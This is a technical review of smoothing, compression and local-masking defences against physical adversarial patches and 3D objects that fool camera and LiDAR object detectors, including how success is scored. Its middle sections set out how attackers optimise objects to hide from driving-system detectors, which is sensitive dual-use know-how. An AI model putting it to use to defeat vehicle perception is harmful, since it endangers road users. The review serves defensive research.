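# Smoothing, Compression and Other Input Transformations as Defences Against Physical Adversarial Objects in Object Detection

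## Physical adversarial objects and how a defence against them is scored

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in sensor data and returns a list of the objects in view and their positions. Self-driving cars, driver-assistance systems and surveillance cameras depend on detectors. A physical adversarial object is a real thing, such as a road sign, a garment or a traffic cone, whose shape or surface someone has optimised so that a detector misses or misreads it. One family of proposed defences, called input transformations, leaves the detector unchanged and smooths, compresses or coarsens the camera image or laser scan before the detector receives it. The aim is to destroy the optimised detail while leaving ordinary objects recognisable. Whether this works has to be tested by experiment, and the result depends a good deal on how the defence is scored.

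### What a detector returns

For a camera image, an object detector outputs rectangles called bounding boxes, each with a class label ("car", "stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers compare each box with a reference box marking the object's true position, usually by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In *Navigating Threats*, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) count a box as a detection only if its IoU and confidence both exceed set thresholds.

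LiDAR works differently. The sensor fires laser pulses and times their return, and each return becomes a point with three coordinates and a reflected intensity. The resulting point cloud holds shape but no colour. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe how Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform, gets from points to boxes:

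- The software drops points outside the region of interest and sorts the rest into a grid of vertical columns, as seen from above.
- For each column it computes eight numbers, among them point count, height and intensity.
- A neural network reads the grid and gives each column a confidence that it contains part of an object.
- The software joins columns scoring above 0.5 into clusters. It keeps a cluster only if the average confidence exceeds 0.1 and the cluster has more than three points, and then fits a 3D box around it.

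An attacker who wants to hide something needs to push it below only one of those thresholds.

Vehicles with both a camera and LiDAR combine their data through multi-sensor fusion. Some designs merge the data inside a neural network. Others use rule-based fusion, which runs the camera and LiDAR networks separately and merges their detections using hard-coded rules for which boxes match and which sensor takes priority. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, found rule-based fusion in both Apollo and Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. The safety argument for fusion is that at least one sensor will usually be right. The paper therefore counts its attack as a success only when both networks miss the object, because no fusion rule can then recover it.

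### How an attacker makes one

The attacker starts from an ordinary object and searches for small changes that lower the detector's confidence. In the 2021 work the search, slightly simplified, looks like this:

minimise over S′: E_t [ L_adv(t(S′)) + λ · L_real(S′, S) ], subject to Δ(S′, S) ≤ ε

Here S is the ordinary object, stored as a mesh of corner points and faces, and S′ is the altered version. L_adv is the confidence that the attack tries to lower. For rule-based fusion, it is the sum of the camera and LiDAR confidences. L_real penalises jagged surfaces, which are hard to print, and shapes that sink below the road, and λ is the weight of that penalty. Each corner point may move by at most ε, which is 2 cm along each axis in the main experiments.

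A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one object, so a loss that suppresses only the best box may just promote the next. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) therefore penalise every candidate box whose confidence and IoU both exceed 0.1. Each box adds −IoU · log(1 − s) to the loss, where s is its confidence, so the penalty is largest for boxes that fit the object well and have high confidence.

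Printing and driving past thousands of trial versions is impractical, so software renders each one into the sensor data. For the camera, it draws the object's mesh into a photograph. For LiDAR, Cao, Xiao and colleagues took the beam directions from a real road scan, computed where those beams would hit the object, and deleted the background points behind it. This limits the attacker somewhat, because points can appear only where a beam meets a surface. The number of points in a grid cell changes in whole steps, so it provides no gradient for the search to follow. Both Cao papers therefore replace the count with a smooth approximation.

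The E_t in the formula is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker optimises the average result over many random placements t so that the object works from more than one spot. In the 2021 experiments, t covered small rotations and shifts in position, and EOT raised the success rate of an adversarial traffic cone from about 80% to about 96% at distances of 5 to 35 metres.

For printed patterns, the random changes usually include scale, perspective and brightness. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, list two further loss terms common in patch attacks: a non-printability score, which favours colours a printer can reproduce, and total variation, which penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. A patch optimised with the total variation term probably has less fine detail for a smoothing filter to remove.

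### Noise, patches, shapes, and what the attacker wants

Research on adversarial inputs began with digital noise, which consists of tiny changes, often invisible to a person, that the attacker makes directly to the image data across the whole image. As Cao and colleagues (2021) point out, almost all published defences addressed digital attacks on image classifiers, not physical attacks on detectors. Rounding pixel values can plausibly erase a change of one or two brightness levels, but an adversarial patch can turn a white pixel black within the small area it covers, and rounding won't erase a change that large. A patch barely alters a LiDAR scan because a sticker changes an object's colour and not its shape. Changing the object's 3D shape affects both the camera and the LiDAR.

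An adversarial object can make a detector miss another object. Tu and colleagues deformed a ball-shaped mesh and simulated placing it on the roofs of cars in real LiDAR scans. The mesh hid the entire car from one detector about 80% of the time.

Hiding attacks make a real object go undetected. Appearing attacks, as Wang, Xie and colleagues call them in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), trigger detections of things that are not there. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographed patches, covers false detections of this kind. It defines a "fooling event" as a predicted box that overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. The threshold is low because patches often produce clusters of small boxes. An attacker can also try to make the detector find an object but give it the wrong label.

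### The scores

Take a set of ordinary objects and a matching set of adversarial ones, and run both through the same transformation and detector.

- Benign detection rate: B = ordinary objects detected ÷ ordinary objects shown.
- Detection rate under attack: A = adversarial objects detected ÷ adversarial objects shown.
- Raw attack success rate for a hiding attack: ASR = 1 − A.

Average precision (AP) also accounts for false alarms. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, TP ÷ (TP + FP), where TP counts correct detections and FP false ones. Recall is the share of real objects found, TP ÷ (TP + FN), where FN counts the misses. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, AP = ∫ P(R) dR, and mAP averages it over classes. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against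 Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses mAP as its main score in digital tests, where a stronger patch produces a lower mAP. A fall in mAP could come from missed pedestrians or from phantom ones, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) therefore reports disappearances, hallucinated objects and misclassifications separately alongside mAP.

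A worse problem with raw ASR is that if a transformation blurs the image so heavily that the detector finds nothing, A is zero and ASR is 100%. Cao and colleagues (2021) found that ASR eventually rose as input quality fell for all four transformations they tried, because neither sensor's network could then detect even the ordinary object.

Yuan and Zhang deal with this by subtracting the failures that occur without any attack. Their "attack gain" is the ASR on adversarial images minus the same failure rate on benign ones, (1 − A) − (1 − B), which is simply B − A. That is nearly enough. But the gain can never exceed B, so an attack that hides every object a weakened detector could still find would look feeble. Dividing by B fixes it:

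corrected ASR = (B − A) ÷ B

This is the fraction of otherwise available detections that the attack removes. Some invented figures show how far the measures can part company:

| Transformation | B | A | Raw ASR | B − A | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 90% | 90 points | 90% |
| Mild | 95% | 60% | 40% | 35 points | 37% |
| Heavy | 40% | 30% | 70% | 10 points | 25% |
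| Extreme | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 points | undefined |

The heavy setting has a much worse raw ASR than the mild one but a better corrected ASR, even though it misses 60% of ordinary objects and is therefore unfit for driving. The corrected figure is only useful when reported with B. It also gets noisy when B is small, because it then depends on a few detections.

A tester who shows the ordinary and adversarial objects in the same positions can use a stricter count. Tu and colleagues count only cars that the detector found before the attack and missed afterwards. This count can differ slightly from the formula's result. In a small test by Cao and colleagues (2021), using an older Apollo LiDAR model, the system detected an ordinary cone at 16 of 20 positions and the adversarial cone at 3. Raw ASR is 17/20, or 85%, but the system also missed the ordinary cone at three of those 17 positions. Of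 the 16 positions where it detected the ordinary cone, the attack succeeded at 14, or 87.5%. The formula gives (16 − 3)/16, or 81%, because it subtracts from those 14 successes the one position where the system detected only the adversarial cone.

Definitions of "success" vary enough between papers that their ASR figures are often not comparable. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) sensibly counts a hiding success only when the clean object passes the confidence threshold and the altered one does not, but then divides by every frame recorded. Under that rule, smoothing so heavy that the detector finds nothing gives an ASR of 0%, the same as a perfect defence, whereas raw ASR would be 100% on the same data. ASR for appearing attacks has the same weakness, since a detector that returns no boxes cannot return false ones.

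The score also depends on how much a predicted box must overlap the object to count as a detection. Tu and colleagues treat a car as missed if no box reaches an IoU of 0.7, so a car with a badly placed box still counts as hidden. For this reason, they also plot results over a range of thresholds. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) instead counts an attack as failed if any predicted box overlaps the object even slightly.

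The measured effect of an adversarial object also depends on the ordinary object it is compared with. In Tu and colleagues' trials, an unmodified couch on a car roof hid the car 23.3% of the time, and the optimised couch hid it 68.6% of the time. Comparing the optimised couch with a bare roof would overstate the effect of the optimisation, because the difference would include the effect of an ordinary couch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) controls for this in the laboratory by showing a blank screen and a patch of random noise in place of the adversarial pattern.

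None of these corrections helps if the attacker in the test was unaware of the transformation. An adaptive attack, which is optimised with the defence included, can give a very different ASR even when the same formula is used.

### Where the test takes place

The easiest test is to render the object digitally into recorded images or scans and run the detector on them. This allows thousands of trials under identical conditions, which a study of many quality settings more or less requires, but the rendering may not be realistic. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in real street photographs that fits each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. Existing attacks failed on most of the images, and success on simpler synthetic versions correlated poorly with success on the realistic one.

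Yuan and Zhang compared digital methods with photographs of printed patches in seven scenes. Overall success rates were similar, at 45.3% for the real patches and 51.7% for digitally pasted copies. But within a metre and at angles above 45 degrees, the pasted patch succeeded in 59.9% of views and the real one in 0.2%. Their own method, which embeds the patch in a 3D reconstruction of the scene, closely matched the real result in that case (0.0%) but overestimated success beyond three metres. The comparison used an image classifier, so the exact figures may not apply to detectors.

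A driving simulator generates sensor data continuously and lets the driving software steer and brake, so the tester can count collisions instead of frames in which the detector missed the object. Cao and colleagues (2021) ran the Apollo driving software this way. The scenes are still computer graphics, and a transformation tuned on rendered surfaces might behave differently on real sensor noise.

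Physical tests include the effects of printing, the camera lens and lighting. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs them in two steps, first photographing printed images and then placing printed patches in real scenes, and reports high success in both. Miniature tests are a compromise for 3D objects. Cao and colleagues (2021) printed their object at 1:6.67 scale, recorded it with a phone camera and a real LiDAR, and scaled the LiDAR points up to road size. This shows that the shape still works after it is printed and recorded by real sensors, but is only weak evidence of how it would work in daylight, at long distances or from a moving car.

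The same group also ran a full-scale test, driving a LiDAR-equipped car around a 75 cm adversarial cube. The detector found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames and the adversarial cube in 1 of 108, a corrected ASR of about 99%. Successive frames from one drive are hardly independent trials, however, and the group lost access to the vehicle before it could run a matching camera test.

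Even a full-scale result for a detector may not hold for a whole vehicle. Wang and colleagues tried three published hiding attacks on four recent commercial car models, in 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. Only two combinations had any effect, and these worked every time. Both used a stop sign and the same car model. One likely reason is that three of the four cars remember a detected sign until they have driven past it, so a hiding attack has to succeed throughout the approach. If the approach contains m moments long enough to register a sign, and the attack hides the sign in each with probability x, it succeeds overall with probability x^m. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so its probability is 1 − (1 − x)^m. If x is 50% and m is 5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. When Wang and colleagues rescored one well-known stop-sign attack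 this way, its success rate was 6.6%, compared with a per-frame average of 56.8%.

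## The case for transforming the whole input

The simplest proposed defence puts one filter between the sensor and the detector and applies it to every pixel of every frame. Its supporters observe that a digital image holds far more detail than anyone needs to recognise what is in it. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that adversarial changes too faint for people to see must lie in this surplus detail, so lossy compression, which already discards what people don't notice, should discard much of the attack as well.

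Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) make a similar argument in *Feature Squeezing*, based on the options available to an attacker. A pixel in an ordinary colour image can take about 16 million values, far more than recognition needs, and the excess gives the attacker more possible images to search. A filter that turns many slightly different images into the same image leaves fewer distinct images to search.

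A filter needs no retraining of the detector, no access to its weights and no knowledge of the attack. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) points out that most operating systems can already read and write JPEG files. The basic filters are also fast. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) lists 0.04 seconds per image for bit-depth reduction and 0.11 seconds for JPEG. Two more elaborate transformations, total variation minimisation and image quilting, took 39 and 32 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car.

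Unlike digital noise, an adversarial patch is plainly visible, so for physical objects supporters need to make the narrower claim that the patch works through fine detail that the detector does not need for detecting ordinary objects. How plausible this is depends on what each filter removes.

### How the filters change an image

JPEG compression followed by decompression goes roughly like this:

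1. The encoder converts red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. It usually halves the resolution of the colour channels, because people are less sensitive to fine colour detail.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform to each block. This rewrites the 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone (the lowest frequency) to something close to a checkerboard (the highest).
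4. It divides each coefficient by a step size from an 8 by 8 quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. The decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size and reverses the other operations.

Most of the loss happens in the rounding. The user picks a quality q between 1 and 100, which scales a standard table T. *Generating Images with Sparse Representations* (2021) gives the usual formula:

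step = floor((s · T + 50) ÷ 100), where s = 5000 ÷ q if q is below 50, and s = 200 − 2q otherwise

In the standard brightness table, the entry for the highest frequency is 99. At quality 90, which is very light compression, s is 20 and the step rounds to 20. A coefficient of 8 at that frequency becomes 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the faint, fine ripple it represents is deleted. One of the lowest frequencies has an entry of 11. Even at quality 10, which is very heavy compression, s is 500 and the step is only 55. A coefficient of 200, representing a strong, broad ripple, becomes 3.6, rounds to 4 and is decoded as 220, a change of a tenth.

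But a pattern's strength matters as much as its fineness. Suppose a patch appears in the image as a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, the finest possible pattern. Its highest-frequency coefficient is about 837. At quality 10 the formula gives a step of 495, which standard encoders cap at 255, and neither step rounds the coefficient to zero.

Liu and colleagues derive a general bound. If an attacker changes no pixel by more than ε brightness levels, no coefficient changes by more than 8ε, so a quantization step above 16ε rounds the change itself to zero. A step of 17 is enough for a change of one level, but a patch that changes pixels by 100 levels could need a step above 1,600, far larger than any in a standard table.

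They also measured one common kind of digital adversarial noise and found it spread almost evenly over all 64 frequencies. JPEG alters low frequencies the least, so part of the noise remains. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that removing low-frequency changes requires compression strong enough to damage recognition.

Median smoothing slides a small window across the image and replaces the pixel at its centre with the median of the values inside. A 3 by 3 window holds nine pixels, so the median is the fifth value when they are sorted. If a single white pixel sits on a dark surface, every window that includes it holds eight dark values and one white, so the median is dark and the pixel disappears. A 2 by 2 white block disappears too, because no window ever holds more than four white values.

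The median is white when at least five of the nine pixels in the window are white. A solid white 3 by 3 block therefore loses only its four corners, and a block 20 pixels wide is practically untouched. Straight edges stay sharp because the window around a pixel beside an edge contains six pixels from that pixel's side and three from the other. But an isolated line one pixel wide, such as a distant post, fills only three of the nine places, so the filter removes it.

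The filter's effect on a physical pattern changes with distance. An isolated stripe ten pixels wide at 5 metres is one pixel wide at 50 metres. The filter would erase the stripe at long range but leave it close up, when the vehicle has the least time to brake. A larger window would erase the stripe at closer range too, but it would also remove more of the ordinary scene.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to a small number of levels. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, Xu and colleagues use:

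x′ = round(x · (2^i − 1)) ÷ (2^i − 1)

Reducing pixel values to three bits leaves eight levels, about 36 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Pixels of 100 and 103 both become 109, so an adversarial change of 3 between them disappears. Near a rounding boundary, the reduction can enlarge a change instead. For example, 91 becomes 73 and 92 becomes 109, so a difference of 1 grows to 36. Pure black and pure white stay the same at any bit depth, so a high-contrast patch keeps its pattern.

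Another option is to add noise. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, write this filter as clip(x + ε · y), where y is drawn from a normal distribution for each pixel, ε sets the noise strength, and clip keeps the result within the valid range. The noise is meant to disrupt an optimised pattern more than the object around it. Meng and Chen call the method naive because it alters images without distinguishing between ordinary and adversarial ones. Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it averages a model's output over many noisy copies to prove a robustness bound.

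Random resizing targets the alignment of the pattern rather than its detail. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) enlarges a 299-pixel-square image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position inside a 331-pixel frame padded with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image, and the attacker cannot know which one the network will receive. The defence would probably do little against a physical attacker, because the enlargement is at most about 10%, whereas a traffic cone looks seven times larger at 5 metres than at 35, and an attacker who uses EOT already optimises for changes in position and size.

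Autoencoder reformation replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into an internal code and then reconstructs the image from it. Meng and Chen train theirs only on ordinary images, to minimise the average difference between input and output. The network learns to reproduce the regularities that ordinary images share, so its reconstruction should weaken or remove detail that doesn't fit them. However, it has to be trained on images that resemble what the vehicle's camera will record.

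### The results that created the hope

Much of the early optimism came from six studies published in 2016 and 2017. All six tested image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, rather than object detectors, and they added the adversarial changes digitally rather than using physical objects.

Three attacks recur in them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign an image to a different class. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) is a slower and stronger optimisation with several versions, one of which changes as few pixels as possible.

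Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, reasoned that classifiers learn almost entirely from JPEG photographs. They suggested that adversarial changes probably push an image outside the set of images JPEG can produce, and that recompression might bring it back. They used FGSM to attack the OverFeat network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and recompressed the attacked images at quality 75. The network classified 58% of the clean images correctly.

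| Change per pixel (out of 255) | Accuracy under attack | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression undid most of the damage from the smallest change and rather little from the largest, even though a change of ten levels is barely visible. The researchers concluded that JPEG was far from a solution. As a control, they took the changes that JPEG had made to each adversarial image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy at the smallest attack strength was then 7%, worse than with no defence. The benefit of compression therefore came from the structure of its changes, which suggests that adding random noise would be a poor defence.

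Das and colleagues asked how much compression to use. They attacked small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-square images in ten classes, and on a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. As they lowered the JPEG quality, the attacks' success fell and then rose, probably because compression artefacts had begun to confuse the networks. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool attack lost much of its effect even at the highest quality setting, 100. They suggest that DeepFool mainly alters colour, which JPEG blurs at every setting.

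They got their best results by training nine versions of the network, each on a different JPEG quality, and having each one classify the image at nine qualities, for 81 votes in all. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 29% to 80% under FGSM and from 27% to 83% under DeepFool. On the traffic signs, it rose from 41% to 73% and from 68% to 92%, respectively. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly. These gains are impressive, but unlike a plain filter, the scheme needs retraining and runs the classifier 81 times per image. The traffic sign experiment was also not a physical test, because the attacker altered the image files and not the signs.

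Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five transformations on ImageNet against four attacks: FGSM, a repeated version of it, DeepFool and C&W. Three of the transformations were JPEG at quality 75, reduction to 3 bits, and averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops. The other two were total variation minimisation and image quilting, the slow methods that Liu and colleagues later timed. Total variation minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the smoothest image consistent with them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5-pixel-square pieces taken from a library of a million clean ones.

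With an unmodified classifier, which could label at most 76% of images correctly, cropping recovered the right label for 40–60% of adversarial images. The two slow methods, total variation minimisation and quilting, recovered it for 30–40%. Retraining the classifier on transformed images helped every method, and the best combination reached about 71% accuracy against attacks built on the original network. When Guo and colleagues instead built the attacks on the retrained networks, still without including the filter, JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak defences. Cropping and the two slow methods still let the networks classify up to half of the adversarial images correctly. The filters fast enough for a vehicle's camera were therefore among the least effective in this comparison. Guo and colleagues attributed the difference largely to randomness, which JPEG and bit-depth reduction lack.

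Results for random resizing seem to support transforming the whole input, up to a point. Xie and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet photographs that their networks had all classified correctly. With random resizing and padding, and no attack, the networks still classified 97.3–99.3% of them correctly. On one network, Inception-v3, DeepFool and C&W each cut accuracy to zero, and the random layers restored it to 98% and 97% respectively. Against FGSM at a strength of ten levels, accuracy rose only from 33% to 52%. The researchers explain that DeepFool and C&W fit their changes so closely to one exact network and input that almost any disturbance spoils them, while FGSM's changes are cruder and survive disturbance better.

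### Feature squeezing and MagNet

Xu and colleagues call their filters "squeezers" and tested them against eleven attacks. The figures below are for the MobileNet network on ImageNet. The two C&W columns show two versions of that attack, one that keeps the total change small and one that changes few pixels.

| Filter | Ordinary images | FGSM | C&W, small total change | C&W, few pixels | Average, nine attacks |
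|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 1% | 10% | 0% | 2.8% |
| 5-bit depth | 69.4% | 2% | 68% | 7% | 30.6% |
| 4-bit depth | 68.0% | 5% | 84% | 38% | 52.1% |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 65.4% | 22% | 81% | 85% | 68.1% |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 62.1% | 33% | 77% | 81% | 67.2% |

Values in the attack columns can be higher than those in the first column because the attacks start from 100 images that the network originally classified correctly, while the first column includes images it misclassifies even without an attack.

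The few-pixel column is the most relevant to patches. That attack drastically changes about 0.3% of the pixels, or some 150 in a 224-pixel-square image. Rounding works poorly against such large changes. Median smoothing does very well, with its best result in this table, because the altered pixels are scattered and each is surrounded by unaltered neighbours in the filter's 3 by 3 window. A printed patch also makes large changes to a small part of the image, but its pixels are all next to each other, so most of them lack the unaltered neighbours that the filter relies on.

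Xu and colleagues proposed using several squeezers together to detect attacks, rather than a single squeezer as a defence. Their system runs the classifier on the original image and on each filtered copy, then compares the probabilities it gives each class. The score for each copy is the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original's, and ranges from 0 to 2. If the classifier gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on the original, and 20% and 80% after smoothing, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The system rejects the image if the highest score from any squeezer exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that it would reject about 5% of ordinary training images.

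The best combinations caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. Against FGSM, they caught only 21% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM's larger changes survive the squeezers, so the model gives the same wrong answer with and without squeezing. The system also rejected 8.3% of ordinary ImageNet images in the final test. At that rate, a camera supplying ten frames a second would produce nearly one false alarm a second. In object detection, filtering can also change the number and position of the boxes, so the system would have to match them up before comparing them.

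MagNet combines detection with repair. One or more autoencoders act as detectors, and the system rejects any image that differs too much from its reconstruction. Images that pass go through another autoencoder, the reformer, and then to the classifier. The reformer is meant to remove changes too small for the detectors to catch. On MNIST, C&W attacks reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy to zero, and MagNet raised it to between 92% and 99.8%, depending on the version of the attack. On CIFAR-10 the range was 78–94%. Accuracy was lowest against the few-pixel version on both datasets. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

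Those success figures count a rejected adversarial image as a correct decision, which is sensible for a website that can refuse an upload. But a vehicle that rejects a camera frame still doesn't know what is on the road. If the attacker was trying to hide an obstacle, the rejection helps only if the vehicle then slows down or relies on another sensor.

A filter could do better against physical objects than the patch arithmetic suggests. Printing, the lens and distance have already weakened the pattern by the time it reaches the detector, and a little more blurring might be enough to bring a borderline object back above the confidence threshold. But attackers who use EOT and the total variation term already favour patterns that survive such losses. In the camera-and-LiDAR experiment by Cao and colleagues (2021), median smoothing reduced the adversarial cone's success rate to 66%, but the attacker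 had not planned for it. The classification defences did badly against attackers who had planned for them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), accuracy with Guo and colleagues' strongest defence fell to 0%, and the attack in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) got past MagNet more than 99% of the time.

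## The case for altering only suspicious regions

Filtering the whole image also removes detail from ordinary objects. Supporters of local smoothing hope to avoid this loss by exploiting a limit on the attacker. Someone who sticks a patch on a stop sign controls only the pixels inside the patch. A defence can therefore search for the patch, then darken, blank out or repaint it, and leave the rest of the image unchanged for the detector.

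Finding the patch is the hard part, because the defender doesn't know what it looks like. The defender has to search for some property that patches have and ordinary scenes mostly lack.

### Local Gradients Smoothing

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, start from the observation that adversarial patches pack a lot of sharp detail into a small area. Their method, LGS, works like this:

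1. At every pixel, measure how quickly the image changes in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b: ‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²).
2. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1 across the image: g = (‖∇x‖ − min) ÷ (max − min).
3. Cut this gradient map into windows of 15 by 15 pixels that overlap by 5. If the average g in a window exceeds 0.1, keep its values. Otherwise set them all to zero.
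4. Put the windows back together into one map, ḡ, and use it to suppress the original image: T(x) = x · (1 − λ · ḡ), with λ · ḡ clipped to between 0 and 1.

The smoothing factor λ sets the strength, and the highest value tested was 2.3. A pixel with a brightness of 200 stays at 200 if no window around it passes the threshold. In a suspicious window, with λ at 2.3 and ḡ at 0.2, it drops to 200 × (1 − 0.46) = 108, and it turns black once ḡ reaches about 0.43. Despite its name, LGS darkens the places where brightness changes fastest rather than averaging neighbouring pixels as a blur does, so a broad white square inside a patch keeps its white interior and gains a black outline.

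Without the windows in step 3, the formula would darken every sharp edge in the picture. Naseer and colleagues report that this made the classification of ordinary images less accurate.

LGS was tested on Inception-v3, an image classifier, with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The attack, LaVAN, fills a small square with optimised noise. The figures are the share of images classified correctly.

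| Defence | No attack | Patch covering 2% | Patch covering 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.7% | 67.7% | 55.7% |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 70.6% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| 3-bit depth | 72.8% | 13.4% | 1.3% |

At its strongest setting, LGS almost eliminated the attack's effect and reduced accuracy on unattacked images about as much as median smoothing or JPEG did. Median smoothing also did well, probably because LaVAN's noise varies from pixel to pixel and doesn't have to remain effective after printing. Against a larger patch covering 10% of the image, LGS restored the correct label in 90.5% of 1,000 cases, median smoothing in 49.1% and JPEG in 45%.

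The set-up helped LGS in one respect. Naseer and colleagues put the LaVAN squares near the image border, where they were least likely to cover the main object, so suppressing a square removed little detail from that object. A patch that hides a pedestrian usually sits on the pedestrian, so suppressing it is more likely to remove detail the detector needs.

The defences were also tested against an attacker who knew about them. The attacker used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs each trial image through the filter but ignores the filter when calculating how to improve the patch. It succeeded 18% of the time against LGS, 73% against JPEG and 75% against median smoothing. This is weaker evidence for LGS than it appears, because BPDA assumes that the filtered image looks much like the original. That assumption is false inside a patch that LGS has blackened, so BPDA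 calculates poor improvements there. An attacker could instead make the patch smooth enough to stay under the threshold.

LGS also works on some detectors. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, used it with a coarser grid to process images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, before passing them to the YOLOv3 detector. An 80×80-pixel patch cut mAP from 52.3% to 26.1% without a defence, but only from 48.9% to 44.0% with LGS. On images without a patch, LGS lowered mAP by 3.4 points.

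### Entropy, mutual information and reconstruction

Jedi, which Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) proposed, looks for disorder instead of sharp edges. It slides a window over the image and calculates the entropy of the pixel values inside:

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of pixels in the window with value v. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0 bits, a window that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and a window in which 256 values are equally common has 8 bits. Entropy does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. A fine checkerboard and a window with one black half and one white half both have an entropy of 1 bit, though LGS would treat them very differently.

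*SpaNN* (2025) presents the rest of Jedi's procedure as an algorithm. Jedi discards everything below a threshold set using entropy statistics from clean images. An autoencoder then fills out the remaining fragments into whole patch shapes, which Jedi repaints from the boundary inward using the surrounding colours. *Saliuitl* (2025) lists dependence on fixed thresholds among the main shortcomings of such defences, and LGS has the same weakness, with its cut-off of 0.1.

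Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi located 90% of patches on average and recovered up to 94% of successful attacks, compared with 75% for LGS. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) got worse results in *PAD*. They counted a patch as located if the mask covered at least half of it, and Jedi located one 75-pixel noise patch only 9.4% of the time. Yet Jedi raised the mAP of the Faster R-CNN detector on that patch from 52.5% to 94.2%. Partial masks may have been enough to disable the patch. But Jedi also lowered attack success on the APRICOT photographs without finding the patches, which Jing and colleagues attributed to its autoencoder resizing the image. If they are right, some of Jedi's success comes from a mild change to the whole input.

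Their own method, PAD, builds two maps of suspicion. The first rests on the idea that a patch has nothing to do with its surroundings. One stretch of brick wall says a good deal about the next stretch, while a patch on the wall says nothing about the bricks. PAD measures this with the mutual information between a window A and each neighbouring window B:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) · p(b)) ]

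If the values in the two windows are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) · p(b), so the logarithm and the sum are both zero. PAD averages the result over the windows above, below, left and right.

By the paper's argument, low mutual information should count as suspicious, but the published equations use average mutual information as the suspicion score and later keep the highest values. The paper may have left out a change of sign. If not, the map must be picking out busy regions, since two small windows with many different values can appear to share a lot of information by chance. It would then be closer to Jedi's entropy map than the explanation suggests.

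To build its second map, PAD recompresses the image as a JPEG at several qualities and records the squared change at each pixel. A region that was already JPEG-compressed changes least when it is recompressed at about the same quality, so a patch pasted in from another file tends to change by a different amount from the photograph around it.

PAD then rescales the two maps, averages them, keeps the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels and removes small isolated specks. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines the regions in an image, provides exact boundaries, and PAD blacks out any region more than half covered by suspicious pixels. Because PAD keeps a fifth of the pixels whether or not the image contains a patch, it leaves patch-free images intact only because the remaining pixels are usually too scattered to cover more than half of any region.

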